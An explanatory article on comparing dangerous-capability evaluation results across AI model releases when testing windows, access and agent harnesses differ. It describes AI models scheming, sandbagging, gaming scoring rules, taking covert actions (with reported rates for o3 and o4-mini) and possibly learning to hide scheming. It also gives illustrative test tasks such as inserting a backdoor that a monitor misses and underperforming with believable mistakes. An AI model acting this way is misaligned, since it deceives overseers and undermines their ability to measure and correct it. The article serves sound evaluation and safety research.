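# Comparing scheming-relevant capability across AI model releases when testing time and elicitation effort differ

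## What a capability score measures, and why releases are compared

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. A model can do this only if it can understand its own situation, plan over many steps and act without its overseers noticing. Before release, developers test new models for these and other dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and let some outside organisations test them too. These include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own; Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

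The results are usually published as scores, and readers compare the new model's score with its predecessor's. Often the two models were tested under quite different conditions. The evaluator may have had three weeks with the old model and one with the new, or may have run the new model with software and prompts built for the old one. Some of the difference between the scores then comes from the testing rather than the models.

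### How an agent test works

A language model by itself only produces text. To find out what it can do, an evaluator connects it to a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent (many sources call it a scaffold). The harness gives the model its instructions and a set of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next action. This repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. A scoring rule then turns the attempt into a number, often pass or fail. The same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators run each task repeatedly.

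METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it measures new models, describes its evaluation process. Staff first get access working and try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix what breaks. They then run each task in a larger test set six times independently, for a total of about 1,000 runs, each with a token limit and a time limit. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring rule, check whether the token limit was high enough, and rescore if necessary. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure fails and some tasks need fixing.

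From these runs METR computes a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of the model's success against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

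### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, changes to the harness, larger budgets or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to get a model to show what it can do. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, one purpose is to keep evaluators from underestimating a model. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the score it could reach with the best available elicitation.

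METR's (2024) guidelines for this work sort the failures behind such gaps into three kinds. Spurious failures have a fixable cause, such as a harness bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, or a model that stops to wait for a confirmation nobody is there to give. "Real" failures have no obvious repair, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs fall in between, because a fix for one task would do harm on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry would make it less accurate on other tasks. A raw score does not separate these kinds, since a truncated prompt and a reasoning failure both score zero. METR advises evaluators to repair every spurious failure or count the run as a success, and to let real failures stand once the final test has begun. It offered this classification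 as reasoned guesswork and had not tested whether the kinds behave as described.

Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves the model can do it, while failing may mean either that the model can't or that the tester didn't find the way to get it done. OpenAI draws the same conclusion in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Its testers are supposed to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available harnesses. OpenAI still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving after the test.

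The argument holds only when a model succeeds by using the ability being tested. A model that memorised a published solution or exploited a flaw in the scoring rule can score above its real ability, so METR has people review suspicious runs.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that evaluations give a lower bound on capability, when the point of running them is to get an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on a measure of risk. The objection is fair, because someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know the most it could do, and a test that reports the least it can do doesn't show that.

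Evaluators can move from a lower bound on a model's capability towards an upper bound in two ways. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) asks them either to elicit performance close to the model's ceiling or to know how to extrapolate to it, for instance from how fast elicitation has improved in the past. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests a demanding stopping rule, under which evaluators continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. A report on post-training gains by METR (2024) supports adding a safety margin for whatever capability further work would unlock. Each of these approaches requires either time with the model or good data on earlier models, and an evaluator testing a new kind of model in a hurry has little of either.

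### What a model would need in order to scheme

Meinke (2025), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on Apollo Research's experiments, names three requirements for scheming. The model needs a goal that it can pursue coherently, situational awareness, and the ability to conclude that deception would serve the goal. Situational awareness includes knowing that its developers did not intend the goal and that they are watching. These are requirements for deciding to scheme, and carrying it out takes other capabilities too, such as acting for long stretches without direction, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI's framework lists these three capabilities among its "research categories", the areas that the company studies but does not yet formally track.

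The tasks below are illustrations of how one could test each ability, except that the backdoor task follows an experiment that Redwood Research describes.

| Ability | A possible test task |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal over many steps | Complete a software project that takes a person a full day, with one requirement stated only at the start, and still satisfy it at the end |
| Situational awareness | Work out from the files on a server which model is running there, who can read its logs and what they check for |
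| Reasoning about deception | Given an overseer's checks and an assigned goal that conflicts with the overseer's, find the report that best serves the goal |
| Acting unnoticed | Solve a programming problem while inserting a backdoor that a monitoring system fails to flag |
| Sandbagging | Score close to 60% on an exam that the model could pass outright, with a believable pattern of mistakes |

In every row, the evaluator tells the model to perform the behaviour being tested, so these tests measure capability, meaning whether a model can do something. Propensity is how often a model does something in given conditions. To measure it, the evaluator leaves out the instruction, sets up a situation in which the behaviour would be advantageous, and counts how often it occurs. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with Apollo Research, reports propensity figures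 for covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. After training against scheming, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

That fall does not show that the models lost the ability. OpenAI points out that such training may remove scheming or may teach a model to hide it better, and that both look the same from outside. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the rates even harder to interpret. Measured propensity can therefore move one way between two releases while capability moves the other.

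Capability and propensity are also hard to measure separately. A model that tends to refuse will score badly on a hacking test it could pass, so its propensity to refuse lowers its capability score. This is why OpenAI wants to test a version that hardly refuses. A propensity test has no maximum for the evaluator to aim for, because changing the prompt to get more of the behaviour changes the conditions, and therefore what the test measures.

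### What the comparisons are for

The most immediate use is in applying safety thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of twelve AI companies against a model in which thresholds work as if-then rules: if a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, safeguards must reach a matching level. OpenAI has two such levels. "High" capability requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" capability also requires them during development. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" on 5 November 2026, having rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, "High". Hacking skill is also relevant to scheming, since OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to act alone for long periods and break out of sandboxes or monitoring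 could defeat the company's other protections.

Comparing releases also determines which models get fuller testing. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so someone has to notice the increase first. If a weak first test misses the increase, the fuller test may never be run.

A developer can act on a capability threshold before it has a final score. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had not finished its assessment, but it had paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Acting early is sensible when test results give only a lower bound, because if that bound is near the threshold, the model's actual capability may well be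 past it. OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

Developers also use scores to argue that a model is not yet able to scheme. This is an inability argument, which holds that the model's intentions do not matter yet because it lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could support safeguards against a misaligned model. When a new release scores about the same as one that passed a review on this basis, developers may want to reuse the earlier argument. The argument then depends on the two scores being similar, so a flaw in either test is also a flaw in the argument.

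Finally, forecasters use scores from many releases to fit a trend. METR fits an exponential curve to time horizons, and this curve matched models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Each point on such a chart is the result for one model under one evaluator's elicitation.

### Capability minus the gap

The definition of the elicitation gap gives a simple identity, with capability standing for what the model could score with the best available elicitation:

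score = capability − elicitation gap

Write it once for the old model and once for the new, subtract, and the result is:

change in score = change in capability − change in the gap

This is true by definition, but it shows that someone comparing two scores doesn't know either of the terms behind each score, because the evaluator observes only the score itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a related quantity, the absolute difference between a benchmark score and the competence it stands for. Two of its warnings also apply here: the difference is meaningful only if both quantities are on a common scale, and it normally can't be estimated without some outside measurement of the competence. Time horizons grow exponentially, so their natural scale is logarithmic. If every test understates the horizon by the same factor, the trend line is too low but the doubling time is correct. If the factor of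 understatement shrinks from release to release, the estimated doubling time is too short.

Suppose the gap between a model's score and what it can do shrinks from one release to the next. The evaluators have learned from the old model's failures, built a better harness and allowed a larger budget, and the new model scores far higher. Part of the increase, perhaps all of it, comes from better testing. If better testing produced the increase, the old model could already do more than its score showed, and it may have been in public use for months, so calling the result a false alarm, as people tend to, is too reassuring.

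Suppose instead that the gap grows. Testers have only a few days with the new model, and it struggles with a tool format that suited its predecessor. Its score stays flat even though its capability has risen, so people keep relying on an inability argument that no longer holds. This is the worse error for safety decisions, because people are more likely to check a surprising jump than an unremarkable score.

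Suppose neither score came from cheating or memorisation, so that the gap between a model's score and what the best available elicitation would show is never below zero. The true gain is then at least the gain in score minus the largest gap the old model could have had, and at most the gain in score plus the largest gap the new one could have. A jump in score can therefore overstate the true gain if the evaluators put too little effort into the old model, and a flat result can hide a gain if they put too little into the new one. Both gaps have to refer to the same date, because elicitation improves and an old score falls further behind the best available every year.

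Equal effort does not produce equal gaps, because models respond differently to the same harness. Several of the spurious failures on METR's list are habits of particular models, such as using only a few of the available tools or assuming that a human will finish part of the job. A harness developed on models without a given habit has no fix for it. METR therefore uses the dev set to choose among several harnesses for each model.

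Small mismatches add up, too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which is mainly about the lag between academic papers and current models, calculates that if nine separate aspects of a test each capture 95% of a model's performance, the test captures 63% overall. At 90% each, it captures only 39%. The calculation treats the aspects as independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor say they interact in practice, so the figures are illustrations rather than measurements. Published papers often omit even basic settings. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, 21.2% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

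Giving two models the same hours, budget and harness removes some causes of unequal gaps between measured and actual capability, but the harness may still suit one model better than the other. Evaluators can find this by reading the transcripts of the failed runs one by one, as METR asks them to do in its guidelines.

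## Establishing how much time and access evaluators had

Readers of a published score can rarely see the transcripts behind it, but two documents usually describe some of the test conditions. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, often has a section on outside testing. The evaluator may also publish its own report, with dates in an appendix. Both are worth reading, because they sometimes give different figures and because a figure such as "two weeks" can mean several things.

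### What "two weeks" can mean

The access window is the calendar time between an evaluator's first access to the model and the end of access or the deadline for results. Working time is the part of that window in which evaluators could test the model, excluding time lost to weekends, broken connections and replaced checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). Time before launch runs from first access to public release, and may continue after testing has stopped. Staff effort is the number of person-days spent. Two people working for ten days and seven people working for three days put in similar effort (20 and 21 person-days), but extra people cannot make the model run faster.

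The length of evaluators' access, the time from first access to launch, and the number of working days available for testing can all differ for the same model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen that collects public statements on access, gives the dates for OpenAI's o1-preview. METR had access to the model from 3 to 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released it on 12 September. METR therefore had six days of access, which included at most five weekdays, and first received the model nine days before launch. It had also had o1-mini, a smaller sibling, since 28 August, so it may have done some of the setup before o1-preview arrived.

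METR says that it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and that its evaluation took three weeks. Both figures fit the dates, since METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Comparing GPT-5's four weeks with o1-preview's six days would mean comparing time before launch with the length of an access window.

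Working time is the hardest of these to determine because doing so requires a day-by-day account of the evaluation. METR published one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model it evaluated "over two weeks" in November 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR gets a connection that shows the model's reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
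| 7 November | METR gets another checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 November | METR learns that the 7 November checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint's results, and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 November | METR publishes the report |

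Before the preliminary report, METR had ten days from first access, seven days with the checkpoint that turned out to be final, and two days after the bug notice. It collected its main results after that notice. Some may have come in after 14 November, but even then METR had at most a week before publication for a process that normally takes it one to two weeks. METR had done useful work in the earlier days, such as reading many of the early checkpoint's failed runs and finding broken tasks. But anyone comparing this model's two weeks with GPT-5's three would still overestimate the time available for the runs that produced the score.

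METR does not say how much time its staff worked on this model. The closest figure in miclchen's list is a head count for GPT-5. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used more than 70 experts over several weeks. Readers can't convert that to person-days without knowing how many hours each expert worked.

### The public record

miclchen made the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, checked only some of the entries, and asks readers to go to the original sources. Its figures match the original documents for GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6. For o3, the document is OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. For Opus 4.6, it is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published by the developer of the Claude models.

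Less is known about the later models. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol describes METR's access in some detail but not how long it lasted. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists a test of cyber safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers cyber tests by UK AISI. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has a dated list of evaluations that includes Claude Opus 5.5 but not Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

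The table also includes the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. "Not stated" means the evaluator's account gives no length. "Not established" means it is unclear whether anyone has published one.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time as stated | First access to release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 days | miclchen, quoting METR |
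| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About a week | METR; miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Not established | miclchen, quoting METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI); three weeks (METR) | Not established | OpenAI; miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Four weeks | METR; miclchen, quoting METR |
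| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 7 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic and a paper by Stein and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 15 days, to METR's published report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days, from 13 November | 11 days, from the start of testing | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not established | miclchen |
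| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Not stated | 12 days, from the first checkpoint | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Not established | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2–9 April | Not established | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Not established | Not established | OpenAI |
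| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR report of 26 June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | UK AISI | Not established | Not established | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | None | Ticong |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR report of 22 September 2026 | METR | Not established | Not established | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | – |

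The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since fifteen working days make three weeks, but neither organisation says whether it was counting working days.

UK AISI's rows may also use different units. It had eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. If the eight were consecutive calendar days starting on Thursday 13 November, they included six weekdays, so working time fell by half, a smaller drop than from eight to three.

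Apollo got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and another on the Monday. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than the 12 days to launch would suggest, and it gave no formal assessment.

Publication dates can also be misleading. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 on 4 April 2025, over a month after the model's release, so its one week of work may not have come before launch. OpenAI's online card for o3 is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model came out. An outside organisation may also have reviewed documents rather than tested a model. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, dated six days after the release, and the dates of that review don't show how long anyone tested the model.

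### Whether testing time is shrinking

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's summary in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the complaint covered both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that a current tester used the word "reckless". When a journalist asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

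METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 about six weeks before the article appeared, which fits this account. Its work on o3 fits less well, since METR had worked on that model for 15 days or three weeks and OpenAI released it five days after the article. Other testers may have had less time. The comparison with GPT-4 is also loose, because the outside experts OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, seven months before launch, were asked to probe the model and give general feedback, which is different from running a fixed set of agent tasks.

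METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that greater access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than past ones. The GPT-5 testing period is also the only one in the table close to the 20 business days that an EU code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had two weeks with the next OpenAI model in the table, though it judged that model a small step beyond GPT-5, and a small step may need less testing.

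UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models was less than a week, then eight days, then three working days, then none before the release of Mythos 5.1. This looks more like a decline, but only the first three entries are lengths of access. UK AISI also tested Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and Ticong reports that neither side has said the relationship is over.

Testers' accounts from 2026 describe worse conditions than the table does. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published that July, some testers say they now get far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also describe a limit that counting days would miss: researchers often get a single endpoint (the connection through which they send requests to the model), share it with other testers, and soon hit its usage caps.

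A cap on tokens per minute can stop evaluators from finishing a test in the time they have. METR's standard test has about 1,000 runs. Suppose, using invented figures, that an average run uses 5 million tokens and the endpoint is capped at 1 million tokens a minute. Running day and night, METR would need 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. If four organisations shared the endpoint equally, it would need about two weeks. An evaluator in that position with a one-week window would have to drop tasks, repeat them less often or lower the token budget.

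Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited endpoints because the arrangement is voluntary and they have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

The published testing windows vary a good deal and show no common trend. They are also a skewed sample, and the skew could be in either direction. An evaluator with too little time may publish nothing, which hides the shortest windows. But evaluators have a reason to mention a short window as a caveat, as METR did when it wrote that its o3 work took "only three weeks", and may not mention a comfortable one. Windows may have shortened during 2026, since the testers' complaints date from that year, but the table has few window lengths from 2026 to check the complaints against.

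### Access other than time

Evaluators often start on an early checkpoint, which may be stronger or weaker than the released model. Anthropic found that snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training had different strengths, with some doing better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomy. Its own assessment counted the scores of every snapshot, and many of its dangerous-capability results are the highest score any snapshot got. Using the highest score is a cautious way to judge risk, but it tends to give a higher result than testing one snapshot, so it shouldn't be compared directly with an outside evaluator's result from a single snapshot.

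A published result sometimes combines tests of different model versions. On each of two long software projects, METR made two attempts with the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three with an early one, and reported that the model failed all five. OpenAI writes that outside assessors of o3 had early checkpoints and launch candidates, yet describes METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints, so a general statement about access does not establish which version produced a particular score. The best evidence is a later confirmation, such as UK AISI's for Opus 4.6. It tested an early snapshot and afterwards confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

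Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, but developers often hide it or show only a summary. With the full text, evaluators can more easily tell spurious failures from real ones and look for signs of sandbagging. METR noticed no such signs in o3's outputs, but according to OpenAI's card, any such signs would not necessarily be detectable in those outputs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the reasoning and again found no signs of sandbagging. The second finding is stronger, but 81 transcripts is a small sample, and METR draws no confident conclusion from it.

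Thirty of those transcripts came from scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max never took the harmful action, and neither had GPT-5 under the same settings. But METR had not seen GPT-5's reasoning in its runs, so it could check only whether the newer model had considered the harmful action or suspected a test.

Evaluators may also have reasons not to use a reasoning endpoint for everything. METR's lacked zero data retention, so the developer could store the data that passed through it. An evaluator might keep secret tasks off such an endpoint to prevent them from ending up in a later model's training data, though METR does not say whether it did.

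Refusals can lower a score substantially. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" snapshots, with the safeguards and harmlessness training removed. METR had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably means something similar. We can estimate the size of the effect from UK AISI's tests of whether models will help with AI safety research, where Opus 4.5 refused in 60% of interactions and Opus 4.6 in 26%. If both models could complete half of the tasks they accepted, and a refusal scored zero, Opus 4.5 would score 20% and Opus 4.6 would score 37%, even though they were equally capable.

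Developers also run safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block hacking requests. In the cyber tests of Mythos 5 that Ticong describes, UK AISI switched off the provider's safeguards and gave the model internet access. A test of another release with the filters on would not be comparable to these.

Information from the developer can save evaluators days of trial and error. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI gave METR some technical background and a subset of its own benchmark results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI also stated that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR accepted this statement without verifying it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness. An evaluator who had such help with the new model but not the old one probably got closer to the new model's best performance than to the old one's.

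Details may be missing from a report because a contract prevented the evaluator from publishing them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed METR's reports on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review was for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

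### What to extract from a report

For each release in a comparison, it helps to look for the following in both the system card and the evaluator's report, and to keep both figures where the two disagree.

- The dates of first access, of each later checkpoint, of the end of access and of public release.
- Whether "days" means calendar days or working days, and how many days the evaluators lost to bugs, outages or a change of checkpoint.
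- How many people worked on the tests, and for how long.
- Which checkpoint produced each score, whether a score is the best of several checkpoints, and whether anyone repeated the test on the released model.
- Whether the evaluators could read the full reasoning, and in how many runs.
- Whether the model could refuse, and which outside safeguards were on.
- Any rate limit, whether other testers shared the endpoint, and which runs the evaluators dropped or shortened as a result.
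- What the developer passed on about elicitation, harnesses and its own results, and whether the evaluators checked it.
- Whether the developer could review the report or block any of it.
- For every blank, whether both documents omit the information or only one of them has been checked.

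## Choosing the agent harness for old and new models

An evaluator comparing a new release with an old one must choose a harness for each model. Even a shared harness may suit one model better than the other. Changing the harness has affected scores by very different amounts across experiments.

### How the main types work

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, divides a harness into three procedures. The first selects what the model sees at each turn, including the instructions, tool descriptions and history so far. The second carries out the model's action and records the result, and the third determines when to stop. Even a minimal harness requires a design choice for each procedure.

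ReAct is the simplest of the common agent harnesses. The model takes an action, sees the result, and then chooses its next action. If the task is to fix a script that reports wrong totals, the model might open the script, edit a line, run it and submit. Each action takes one call to the model, and nothing checks an action before it takes effect.

Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness executes only the highest-rated proposal. With the broken script, one actor might propose rewriting the whole function and another might propose printing the intermediate totals first, and the raters would choose between them. Each advisor, actor and rater is a call to a model, so one step takes several times as many calls as in ReAct.

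In a planner-then-executor harness, the model first writes a plan without tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. This can keep it from wandering off task, but the model must commit to a plan before it can inspect the task's files.

Developers also sell their own harnesses. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. METR notes that both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, such as to keep a to-do list on long tasks. It also notes that each developer has optimised its product for its own models. METR regards ReAct and Triframe as general harnesses, although it originally built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview.

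On long tasks, the history can exceed what the model can read at once. Some harnesses then drop the oldest messages (truncation). Others replace part of the history with a summary (compaction or context compression).

Adding features to a harness doesn't reliably improve results. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal command-line harness, and added components one at a time. On a benchmark that requires writing whole programs, dedicated file tools and task-specific subagents helped most consistently. General-purpose subagents and context compression sometimes lowered the score.

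### An early case: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In January 2025, METR published results for the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a pre-release checkpoint of OpenAI's o1. Sonnet's performance matched about one hour of human work. o1 did slightly worse in METR's baseline harness, but matched about two hours in a harness tailored to it.

The baseline results alone suggest that o1 was a little weaker than Sonnet, but comparing each model's best result suggests that o1 could do twice as much. Tailoring the harness more than doubled o1's figure, so its effect was at least as large as any difference between the two models.

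o1's two-hour figure is a fair comparison with Sonnet's one hour only if METR put similar work into a harness for Sonnet, and it is unclear whether it did. If Sonnet had only the baseline harness, the tailored result shows that o1 could do more than its first score suggested, but not which model was stronger. If tailoring had helped Sonnet as much as it helped o1, Sonnet would have reached slightly more than two hours and kept its small lead. If it had raised Sonnet's figure by only half, to an hour and a half, o1 would have been ahead.

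Both models certainly used the same harness only in the baseline results. Those results don't settle the matter either, because that harness evidently suited o1 badly.

### Large effects on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses using the same five models and the same 139 questions. The questions came from two difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark that requires a model to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Each model had three attempts at each question in each harness.

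The three harnesses were ReAct, a planner-then-executor, and Planner-Actor-Rater, which is loosely based on Triframe. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater checks the answer and sends it back if it is wrong or badly formatted. Triframe's raters instead choose between actions before the harness executes one.

The table gives the share of correct attempts on the harder questions. Many runs with Anthropic's models stopped early because Anthropic's interface returned an error code the testing software could not handle. The first figure in each cell counts these runs as wrong, and the figure in brackets excludes them.

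| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace's headline result is a gap of 28 percentage points within one model, Opus (56% versus 84%). The ReAct harness had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The gap therefore combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges.

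Some runs were also missing from 15 of the 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty level, all of them with Anthropic's models. If the broken runs count as wrong, the Opus gap falls to 14 points. Leaving them out is fair only if they were no harder than the others. They may well have been harder, because the error appeared in runs long enough for the software to have removed earlier steps from the history. The true gap for Opus, tools included, is probably between 14 and 28 points.

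Starace had planned to run the models with their reasoning modes on but left them off to control costs. Reasoning was off for every harness, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities would normally turn it on. A planner or a rater may supply some of the deliberation that a reasoning model does by itself. If so, the gaps between harnesses would be smaller with reasoning on.

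Comparing Planner-Actor-Rater with planner-then-executor is cleaner because both had identical tools. The difference for Opus then shrinks to between 1 and 4 points. Gemini, which completed every run, scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Haiku did better with Planner-Actor-Rater, scoring 46% against 23% on the easier questions, where it lost few runs. Its lower score with planner-then-executor may be partly due to formatting, because that harness has no rater to catch answers in the wrong form. The cleaner comparison still shows large harness effects, but for Gemini and Haiku rather than Opus, the model in the headline.

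Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. That held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions once broken runs were excluded, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the structured harnesses than Haiku did. The harness also affected how the models ranked. In ReAct, Opus was well behind Gemini and GPT-5.5. In Planner-Actor-Rater, it was ahead of both when broken runs were excluded, but still behind both when they were counted as wrong.

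### No clear gain from Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR reported testing whether its own harnesses were limiting models' performance. It had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and of GPT-5 in Triframe. A staff member then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, after adding messages with the model's remaining token count and retries for timed-out requests.

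METR then looked for tasks on which the products did much worse than its own harnesses and read the transcripts from those tasks for technical faults. Some correct answers had scored zero because they contained an extra space or line break, so METR rescored them. It also checked the runs for cheating.

METR compared the harnesses using bootstrapping, which means drawing many random resamples of the data and repeating the comparison on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were almost evenly matched. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code a larger token budget barely changed its result. Earlier tests of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had also shown no major improvement.

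The transcripts suggest that Claude Code and Codex, which software engineers value, did no better here because people normally use them interactively, while METR's tasks have no human in the loop. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by reporting to a user and offering to do more if asked. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of trying another approach.

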